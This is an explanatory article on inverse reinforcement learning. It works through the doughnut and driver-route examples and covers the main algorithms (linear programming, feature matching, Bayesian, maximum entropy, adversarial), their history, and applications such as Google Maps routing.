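# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what people want from what they do, and the risk of machines deciding what is good for them

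## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function that best explains an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is by the agent's own goals. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program is given a reward function and finds, largely by trial and error, behaviour that scores well on it. Engineers use IRL to teach robots tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and economists use a closely related method to predict how people will respond to a new tax. IRL could also let machines learn what people want without asking them, and so act on needs that nobody has voiced. That use raises the old ethical question of who decides what is good for a person.

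A simple example shows why it is difficult to infer a goal from behaviour. Every morning an office worker passes a table and takes either a doughnut or a piece of fruit from it. Over ten days the worker takes the doughnut eight times and the fruit twice. Someone then installs a machine that can put one of the two on the worker's desk before the worker arrives, and has to decide which one it should be.

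Perhaps the worker prefers doughnuts and has fruit now and then for a change. Perhaps the worker is trying to eat less sugar and managed it on only two of the ten days, in which case fruit would be the more helpful thing to bring. Or perhaps the doughnuts looked stale on two mornings. All three explanations fit the ten observations. A machine that copies the pattern without choosing an explanation, bringing eight doughnuts to two pieces of fruit in random order, will sometimes bring fruit on a morning when the worker wants a doughnut.

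### The forward problem and the inverse problem

To turn such stories into something a computer can work on, researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made over time. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define it by five parts:

- States, S: the situations the agent can be in. For the worker one state will do, standing at the table with both items on offer.
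- Actions, A: here, take the doughnut or take the fruit.
- Transitions, T(s′|s,a): the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The same table comes round the next morning whatever the worker took, so this probability is 1.
- Reward, R(s,a): suppose, for now, 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the fruit.
- Discount factor, γ: the weight on later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a doughnut tomorrow counts for nine tenths of a doughnut today.

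"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If eating a doughnut yesterday makes the worker more likely to choose fruit today, the one-state version is too simple, and we can fix it by making yesterday's choice part of the state.

A policy, π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The worker's record suggests 0.8 for the doughnut and 0.2 for the fruit, though ten days is thin evidence for either number. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

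V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The worker's policy earns 0.8 a day on average, so its value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. Taking the doughnut every day would have a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The forward problem goes from reward to behaviour: given all five parts, find the policy with the highest value. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies Bellman's equation,

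V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the best value available now is the best obtainable sum of today's reward and the discounted value of wherever today's action leads. For the worker this gives V* = 1 + 0.9V*, so V* = 10, and the best policy is a doughnut every day.

In the inverse problem, the learner is not given the reward function. Instead, it has a record of states and actions from a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour it observes, and must find the reward function that best explains that record.

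Simply inverting Bellman's equation fails for the worker, because a perfect maximiser with rewards of 1 and 0 would take ten doughnuts out of ten. It could split its choices eight to two only if the two items were worth exactly the same, and then the split would not be evidence of a preference. So the learner needs a further assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour, including why people sometimes take what looks like the worse option. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. They add that a complete account of the link between human preferences and behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. IRL programs use a much simpler model, usually of a person who chooses well but with some noise.

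### Why work backwards

For some tasks, nobody needs to infer the goal from behaviour, because it can be written down directly. In chess the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program can learn superhuman play from that alone. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is far from clear what the reward formula should be.

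Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 whenever the car brings its speed closer to that of the car it must slot in behind, and −1 whenever the speeds move apart. This formula ignores spacing. The car should also enter at a safe distance behind one vehicle without cutting in too close ahead of the next. The designer can add terms for these distances, but then has to balance the terms by trial and error. A program may also exploit a flawed formula in ways its designer never wanted, a danger that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) mention in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Recordings of real drivers merging already exist, and they reflect trade-offs that few drivers could put into numbers.

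Even a reward that produces excellent results can miss such trade-offs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Remonda and colleagues (2021), whose simulated racing drivers learned from a hand-written reward based on lap time. The simulated drivers matched human speed but handled the car in a fundamentally different way, which hardly matters in a race but might bother a passenger a good deal.

Another way to use demonstrations is to copy them without inferring a reward. This is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses recorded pairs of states and actions to fit a model that predicts the action from the state. (Gammelli and colleagues class IRL as a branch of imitation learning, but Rawat and Rust use the term for methods that learn a policy directly, which is the sense here.) The advantage of cloning is that it needs no theory of what the demonstrator wants or how well the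 demonstrator pursues it. It may be enough when the machine will face the same situations as the demonstrator.

Copying becomes less reliable when the situations differ from those in the data. A system trained to copy a human driver makes small errors that put it in positions the human never got into. The data don't cover those positions, so it makes further errors. Lu and colleagues (2023) found that combining imitation with reinforcement learning cut a self-driving system's safety failures by 38% compared with imitation alone. This is stronger evidence against pure imitation than for inferring rewards in particular.

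Inferring the reward is useful because it should carry over to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A copied rule such as "turn right at this junction" is useless at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a preference for fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere on the map. The reward is also far more compact. With 1,000 junctions and three possible turns at each, writing down a policy takes 2,000 separate probabilities, while a reward based on speed limits and stop signs takes two weights.

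In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine tested whether an inferred reward is still useful when the learner's body changes. They disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after the learning stage. An imitation method failed completely on the altered body, but a program trained afresh on the inferred reward developed a new crawling gait. Such transfer is not guaranteed, because more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour and the wrong one may mislead in a new setting. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that transfer to any new environment is possible if the learner observes at least two experts whose environments differ enough. With a single expert, the result covers only small changes to the environment.

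A reward function is also informative in itself. Biologists have used IRL to study animals' goals, and economists infer preferences to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars so heavily that there is little record of how Danes behave under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon emissions. A model of past buying habits alone could not have supported that forecast, but its accuracy depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

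### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson pioneered the theory of revealed preference, which treats purchases as evidence of what consumers prefer. Under this theory, someone who takes a doughnut when fruit is equally available reveals a preference for the doughnut.

Engineers approached the inverse problem through control theory. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, the rule a controller uses to turn measurements into actions, and asked for every performance index that the law would optimise. A performance index plays the role of the reward function. By asking for every index rather than just one, Kalman allowed for several answers. He solved the problem completely for a narrow class of systems, those with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a single control variable.

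*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) brought sequences of choices into economics by studying the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had to decide when to replace an old engine. Rust treated his decisions as the solution to a problem of optimal timing and estimated the model behind them. The approach grew into a field called dynamic discrete choice.

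In computer science, the problem dates from Russell's three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). It proposed inferring rewards from behaviour, partly as a way to build computational models of humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify directly. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the problem for MDPs, described all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal, and gave the first three algorithms.

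The two traditions developed separately and arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust (who also studied the bus engines) show that a standard economic model and a leading family of IRL methods give identical formulas for the probability of each choice, under a particular assumption about the random part of behaviour. The two traditions explain that randomness differently. Economists typically assume that people always choose the best option, but partly on the basis of things the observer cannot see. In IRL the randomness is part of the policy itself, and some methods treat it as error.

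The two accounts can fit the record equally well, but which one is true matters to the worker. If the worker chose fruit on those two days for a good reason that the record doesn't show, such as a large breakfast, then a machine that brings a doughnut every morning will get it wrong about twice in ten days. If the fruit was a slip, the same machine improves on the worker's own choices.

### Copying a skill and serving a person

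How much a wrong explanation matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. According to Skalse and Abate, a reward used to reproduce a skill need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it leads to good behaviour, but one used to understand what someone wants has to capture that as faithfully as possible.

The relaxed standard has firm support in the first case. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This is possible because a learner that resembles the expert in every respect the reward could depend on will score about the same as the expert, whatever the true reward is.

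The guarantee is worth having when the demonstrator is a skilled pilot. It offers less when the demonstrator may be acting against their own goals, as the doughnut figures show. Take two candidate reward functions, one that gives 1 for a doughnut and 0 for fruit, and one that gives the reverse because the worker really wants to eat fruit and keeps giving in. Suppose also that the worker eats whatever is on the desk. With γ = 0.9 as before, the machine's options have these values to the worker:

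| What the machine brings | If the worker really wants doughnuts | If the worker really wants fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut on 80% of days, at random | 8 | 2 |
| Doughnut every day | 10 | 0 |
| Fruit every day | 0 | 10 |

The first row shows a machine that copies the worker. Under either reward, it does exactly as well as the worker did unaided, which is poor if the worker wants fruit. A machine can do better only by acting on an assumption about what the worker wants, and if that assumption is wrong, the result is worse than no help. A canteen manager who needs to know how many doughnuts to order for the next ten days can order eight without knowing what the worker wants.

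## How is a reward function computed from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in how good they assume the demonstrator's choices are, and in how they choose a reward function when several fit the demonstrations. Researchers developed most later methods to fix a particular weakness in an earlier one.

A small example illustrates nearly all of the methods. A driver can get from home to work by three routes, and over ten trips takes route A five times, route B four times and route C once.

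| Route | Tens of minutes | Hills | Trips out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Travel time and hills are features, measurable properties that the reward might depend on. Most early methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, here

reward of a route = w₁ × (tens of minutes) + w₂ × (hills)

so the problem comes down to finding w₁ and w₂. A learner can estimate two weights from far less data than it would need for a separate reward on every stretch of road. The catch is that somebody has to choose the features. If the driver really takes route A because it passes a bakery, no pair of weights on time and hills will show it.

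### Linear programming

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell's paper of 2000, starts from the demonstrator's complete policy and assumes that it is optimal. Once the policy is fixed, the value of each state depends on the rewards in a simple, linear way: double every reward and every value doubles. The statement "this policy is optimal" therefore turns into a list of linear inequalities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write them like this for rewards attached to states:

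(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every other action a

Here r is the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P* is the table of transition probabilities when the agent does what the demonstrator does, Pₐ is the same table for some other action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. So the inequality requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

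Many useless reward functions pass this test. If every state has the same reward, for instance, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding two preferences. The demonstrator's action should beat the best alternative by as wide a margin as possible, and as few states as possible should carry any reward. The program therefore maximises

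(sum over states of the margin over the best alternative) − λ × (sum of the sizes of the rewards)

and keeps each reward between a fixed minimum and maximum, because otherwise the margins could grow without limit. The number λ sets how much the second preference counts. If λ is too large, the best answer is a reward of zero everywhere.

This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. Zhu and colleagues tried it on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, in which an agent moves one square at a time, with a 10% chance of moving at random instead. The solver took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered rewards matched the true best policy in 94% of the squares. That is a good result, but the conditions were easy because the solver had the demonstrator's entire policy and that policy was optimal.

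The driver is harder to fit. If all three routes are optimal, they must be equally good, and the only weights that make them so are w₁ = w₂ = 0. The program could instead treat route A as the policy and the other five trips as noise. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and λ is small, the widest margin then comes from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = +1, which give route A a score of −1 and the other two routes −3 each. These weights imply that the driver enjoys hills and dislikes long trips. But the trips on route B, which the program treated as noise, are evidence against this, because a driver with those preferences would be unlikely to take a longer, flat route four times in ten.

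Ng and Russell also gave a version that works from a finite set of recorded paths, which is what researchers usually have, but it too assumes optimal behaviour. Zhu and colleagues relax the assumption for demonstrators who pursue one goal after another, such as an animal in a laboratory task. They split the record where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each stretch. This helps only if another method can first find those changes.

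### Feature matching

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng introduced a less demanding method. It needs recorded paths and a list of features, and the demonstrator may be imperfect. The method adds up each feature's values along each path, using a discount factor γ to give later steps less weight, then averages the totals over all the paths. Abbeel and Ng call these averages feature expectations and write them as μ.

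Ignoring discounting, the driver's average trip takes (5 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 2.6 ten-minute units, or 26 minutes, and crosses 0.6 hills. The average reward per trip is therefore 2.6w₁ + 0.6w₂. A learner whose trips have the same two averages earns the same average reward for any values of w₁ and w₂, so it can do as well as the driver without knowing the weights.

The algorithm closes the gap in features step by step:

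1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. If even that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection and return to step 2.

In step 2, the inverse step, the learner guesses the reward that would make the demonstrator look best. If the learner's policies cross too many hills, for example, the guessed reward will penalise hills and the next policy will avoid them. At the end, the learner mixes the collected policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the demonstrator's.

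Abbeel and Ng also proved how many recorded paths are enough. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs no more than

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

paths, where k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a bigger road map does not by itself call for more demonstrations. Halving the tolerance calls for four times as many.

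The weakness of feature matching is that many different behaviours can have the same averages. Suppose the map also has a fourth road, which takes 30 minutes and crosses one hill. A learner that splits its trips 40% to route A, 40% to route B and 20% to the fourth road averages 26 minutes and 0.6 hills, the same as the driver, who never used the fourth road. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that feature matching gives no rule for choosing between such mixtures. This is a problem mainly for a machine that has to predict where the driver will go, rather than just perform as well as the driver.

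### Bayesian IRL and the Boltzmann rule

Neither of these methods says how often a demonstrator will take a worse option. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a formula for it:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Researchers call a demonstrator who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the same formula for the energies of molecules. Better actions are more likely, and every action has some chance of being chosen. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. With β = 1, each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of choosing an action by e, about 2.7.

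This rule can explain the office worker's eight doughnuts and two pieces of fruit. Today's choice has no effect on later mornings, so the difference in value between the two options is the difference in reward. The odds of a doughnut are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Setting exp(β × difference) equal to 4 with β = 1 gives an estimated reward for a doughnut that is ln 4, or about 1.39, units higher than for fruit. A different β would change this estimate.

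With a positive β, the rule also assumes that the option someone takes more often is better by their own goals, though the record of their choices leaves this open. The model therefore cannot represent a worker who wants fruit but gives in to doughnuts on eight mornings out of ten.

Ten mornings are too few to pin the difference down to 1.39, and Ramachandran and Amir do not try to produce a single answer. They use Bayes' theorem to give every candidate reward function a probability:

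P(R | record) ∝ P(record | R) × P(R)

The prior, P(R), is how plausible the reward function was before anyone saw the record, and the posterior, on the left-hand side, is how plausible it is afterwards. The ten choices have a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067, if the estimate of 1.39 is right, and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.0010, if the worker has no preference. If the two hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the worker has no preference falls from one half to about one eighth, which is still too high to ignore.

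The prior can express general knowledge about goals, such as that most states have little or no reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with such a prior, and an optimal demonstrator whose whole policy is known, the most probable reward function is the one Ng and Russell's linear programme finds. So preferring few rewarded states amounts to a belief about what goals are like, although it looked like a computational convenience.

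"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" advises against relying on the most probable reward function, because the posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest one may not be typical. The average reward function is more representative. The policy that is optimal for it also has the smallest expected loss across all the candidates, so the learner has to plan only once.

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the program explores it with a random walk. It starts from some reward function, proposes a small change and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new version is. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited approximate the posterior. Judging a proposal requires its Q* values, which come from solving the forward problem. To save time, the program keeps its current best policy and computes a new one only if the proposed reward would make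 some other action better.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states. They used two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had not quite finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, their method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, which is some evidence that the Boltzmann rule can work for demonstrators who do not follow it exactly.

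### Maximum entropy IRL

Applying the Boltzmann rule one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. At the first junction the driver chooses between the separate route and the shared road. The best value available is the same either way, so each option gets a probability of 50%, and the two routes that share the road get 25% each. On the return journey the roads branch in different places, so the percentages change even though the routes are as good as before.

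Their solution was to apply the exponential to whole paths:

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ is its list of feature totals and θ is the list of weights, so θ·f_ζ is the path's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, wherever they branch.

The name refers to entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions whose average features match the demonstrator's, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, so it favours one path over another only as far as the features require. This removes the ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method, which many distributions could satisfy.

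To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded paths. They work with its logarithm:

L(θ) = Σ log P(ζᵢ|θ) = Σ θ·f_ζᵢ − m log Z(θ), summing over the m recorded paths

The gradient shows how L changes as each weight changes. Divided by m, it is

∇L / m = f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f_ζ

where f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature count and the sum is the average count that the model predicts. In short, the gradient is observed minus expected feature counts. If the demonstrator crosses fewer hills than the model predicts, the gradient for hills is negative and the weight on hills should go down. When the two counts agree, L has reached its maximum. At that point the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee holds here as well.

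The computation is a loop. Given the current weights, the program solves for behaviour, which means working out how often the model would take each path. It then compares the predicted feature counts with the observed ones, changes each weight in proportion to the difference and starts again. For the driver, starting from zero and adding the full difference each time, it goes like this:

| Stage | Weight per ten minutes | Weight per hill | Predicted share of A, B, C | Predicted tens of minutes, hills |
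|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.00, 0.67 |
| After 1 update | −0.400 | −0.067 | 46%, 33%, 21% | 2.75, 0.67 |
| After 2 updates | −0.546 | −0.136 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 2.67, 0.67 |
| At the end | −0.805 | −0.582 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 2.60, 0.60 |

With only three routes, the final weights are easy to check by hand. Routes A and C differ only by 20 minutes, and the driver takes A five times as often, so −2w₁ = ln 5 and w₁ is about −0.805. Route A is ten minutes shorter than B but has one more hill, and the driver takes it 5/4 times as often, so 0.805 + w₂ = ln(5/4) and w₂ is about −0.582. Since w₁ is the weight on each ten minutes, the ratio w₂/w₁ of about 0.72 means the driver would accept roughly seven extra minutes to avoid a hill.

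Suppose a new route D opens, which takes 10 minutes and crosses three hills. The exponentials of the four scores are 0.112 for A, 0.089 for B, 0.022 for C and 0.078 for D. D gets about 26% of the total, and the shares of A, B and C fall to 37%, 30% and 7%. Copying the driver's past choices gives no forecast for D, because D is not among them.

The forecast depends on assumptions that ten trips cannot test. The driver has never faced a route with more than one hill, and the model assumes that the third hill is exactly as unpleasant as the first. The exponential formula also handles near-duplicate routes badly. If the new road instead ran beside route B and matched it in both features, the model would give each of the two 29% of the trips. Their combined share would be 57%, up from 40% for route B alone, even though the new road offers the driver nothing different. Economists call this the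 red-bus/blue-bus problem.

Listing every path on a real map is impractical, since a trip with 20 junctions and two choices at each has more than a million possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the method to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, instead make two passes over the map. The backward pass starts from the destination and computes, for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from there. Comparing these sums gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts from the origin and uses these probabilities to compute how often the driver is expected to visit each state. Multiplying the expected visits by each state's features gives the expected feature counts.

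The method is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as turning left usually does. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart later replaced this approximation with a version called maximum causal entropy, which many newer methods use. It again models choices one action at a time, but uses a "soft" value that gives a state credit for every good way of continuing instead of only the best one. In the example with three equal routes, the road shared by two of them gets two thirds of the traffic at the first junction, and each route gets one third overall.

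### Adversarial methods

Maximum entropy IRL in this form requires hand-picked features, a model of how actions change the state, and few enough states for the program to visit them all. A robot hand meets none of these conditions, because nobody knows which features matter, its designers may have no accurate model of how objects slip and roll, and its joints can take any angle. Researchers would like to replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent almost any reward function, but then they need another way to compute the expected half of the gradient.

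Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning (2016) estimates it from samples. The learner trains a policy alongside the reward and records the paths the policy takes. It then counts each path in proportion to how likely the path is under the reward model, divided by how often the policy produces it. If a policy tried the driver's three routes equally often, the learner would count those trips under the final weights in the ratio 0.112 to 0.089 to 0.022, or about 5 to 4 to 1, which matches the driver's own proportions. As the reward improves, the policy trained on it also improves, and more of the samples fall on paths that the reward model makes likely.

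Weighting whole paths makes the estimates erratic because a few samples can dominate the total. Fu and colleagues tested an adversarial version of guided cost learning on four simulated control tasks, and it worked only on the simplest, balancing a pendulum.

Adversarial training pits two neural networks against each other. One, the generator, produces imitations, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the idea to learn from demonstrations, and people usually refer to the method as GAIL. The generator is the learner's policy. The discriminator looks at a piece of behaviour and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, gives the contest as

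max over π, min over D: −E_learner[log D] − E_demonstrator[log(1 − D)]

where E stands for an average over the behaviour of the learner or the demonstrator. The discriminator adjusts D to tell the two apart. The policy, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with −log D as its reward, tries to make its behaviour look like the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon report large gains over earlier methods of the same kind at imitating complex behaviour.

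GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward function. −log D serves as a reward during training, but it stops being informative once the learner takes routes A, B and C in the driver's proportions. The discriminator can then do no better than guess, so it outputs 0.5 for every trip, and the reward is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, whichever route the learner takes. Training a new program on that reward would not favor the 20-minute route over the 40-minute one, and no one could use the reward to forecast traffic on a road that has just opened.

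Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that the reward survives. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator, and it has to take the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

The learner's own action probability, π(a|s), is already known, so only the function f has to be learned. When training succeeds, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now means exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability of each action. For the driver, f would be ln 0.5 = −0.69 for route A, −0.92 for B and −2.30 for C. These values differ by the same amounts as the route scores in the maximum entropy solution.

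In longer tasks f has a defect as a reward, because it mixes up what the demonstrator wants with how the demonstrator gets it in one particular environment. A left turn scores highly just because it was the right turn to make on the old map. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h captures how useful each state is for reaching better states, which leaves g to represent the reward itself. The function g provably equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the outcome of each action is certain.

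In their experiments on small random problems with 16 states, g recovered the true reward when it could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, it learned something close to the demonstrator's policy, and a program trained on it in an altered environment did only slightly better than chance. The simulated ant with two disabled legs scored 130 with the inferred reward, against −59 for GAIL's policy and 316 for a program trained on the true reward. Restricting g to states assumes that the demonstrator's reward doesn't depend on actions, which may be wrong. On a running task with no change of body or surroundings, the restriction cut a simulated cheetah's score from 1,839 to 892.

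Training two networks against each other is also hard to keep stable, because the reward keeps changing as the policy improves and neither may settle. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) returns to maximising the likelihood directly. Its method limits the size of each change to the reward, which guarantees that the likelihood never falls from one step to the next. The practical algorithm matched or beat the leading methods on simulated robots and on a record of real animal behaviour.

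### The cost of solving the forward problem

Most of these methods solve the forward problem as a step. Abbeel and Ng solve it once per round, Ramachandran and Amir solve it whenever a proposed reward changes the best policy, and Ziebart and colleagues solve their version of it every time the weights change. The same loop appears in economics. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Rust's 1987 method searches over possible rewards and solves Bellman's equation again for each one.

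According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one pass through Bellman's equation is roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states. On a map with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, that is 3 million operations. With γ = 0.99, each pass removes about 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error to a thousandth of its starting value takes nearly 700 passes, or about 2 billion operations, for a single trial reward. An ordinary computer can do that, and it takes far fewer operations if each junction leads to only a few others.

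The computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions in the state. A robot arm with seven joints has ten million positions if each joint's angle is divided into ten steps. One pass could then take 100 trillion operations for every action. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Neural networks reduce the computation by approximating the values, but training a new policy for each new reward is still slow.

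Programs commonly save computation by only partly solving the forward problem. They improve the policy by one or a few steps, update the reward, and then return to the policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, describe this single loop as needing relatively little computation but still being a source of instability, since the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other.

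A different saving comes from running the calculation in the other direction. Finding values from rewards is slow, but finding rewards from values takes a single subtraction:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max Q*(s′,a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over the actions available there. If the worker's rewards are 1 for a doughnut and 0 for fruit, as in the first calculation about the table, then Q* is 10 for a doughnut and 9 for fruit. Subtracting 0.9 × 10 from each gives 1 and 0 again.

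In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues use this shortcut to make Bayesian IRL practical on larger problems. They train a neural network to estimate Q* for each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. They use the Boltzmann rule to measure how well the estimates account for the demonstrations, and the subtraction to convert them into a distribution over rewards, which the program compares with the prior. The program never has to solve the forward problem for a trial reward. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method that can learn from raw images, and they demonstrated it on tasks including two Atari video games.

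This speed requires some approximation. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the uncertainty about values is bell-shaped, and they estimate the maximum in the formula rather than computing it exactly. The network also learns about uncertainty only where it has data, so they recommend adding recordings of other behaviour to make the estimates meaningful in situations the demonstrator never entered.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues remove the loop for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering a robot arm, by computing the reward in stages that each run once. They first fit a diffusion policy to the demonstrations. This is a neural network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections, each moving it towards an action the demonstrator would be more likely to take. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule, more likely actions are also more valuable, so the corrections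 give the slope of the demonstrator's value function. The program then reconstructs the values from their slopes, adjusts them to be consistent across states and obtains the reward by subtraction.

The method was tested on mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. In most cases training took a third to half as long as with the fastest alternatives, and the recovered rewards were as good or better. However, the method still relies on the Boltzmann rule, which treats more likely behavior as more valuable. A demonstrator with a consistent bad habit would leave the same slopes in the data as one who valued the result, so the program would compute a reward for the habit.

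## Where has it worked, and how is it used with language models?

One early success of IRL was a radio-controlled helicopter at Stanford, which Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng trained to fly flips, rolls and loops. An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre several times, never perfectly. The program used what the attempts had in common to estimate the path the pilot was aiming for, and it learned how heavily to penalise different departures from that path. The helicopter eventually flew as well as the pilot, and often better.

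Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict what people do rather than outperform them. They fitted their maximum entropy method to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, then tested it on trips they had left out of the fitting. The predicted routes overlapped with the drivers' real routes more than the fastest routes did.

### Google Maps

Google later applied the same idea to the world's roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) presents a reward model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. Each of its 200 million states is a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns from one stretch to the next. Rawat and Rust call this the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting.

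The reward for driving along a street does not depend on the destination, so Google can compute each street's reward once, store it, and answer each request with an ordinary route-finding program.

The paper reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the traveller took. Google compared the model with its existing formula, which takes the predicted travel time and adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The formula matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide and the new model matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The gain for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds was 24%.

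The choice of algorithm made little difference to these results. In tests on nine cities, three algorithms that treat drivers' choices as partly random scored within one percentage point of each other when they used the most detailed reward model. The best of them, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL, assumes that drivers weigh every alternative for the next ten steps and follow the best route after that. The engineers suspect that people do plan this way, though such a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence for it.

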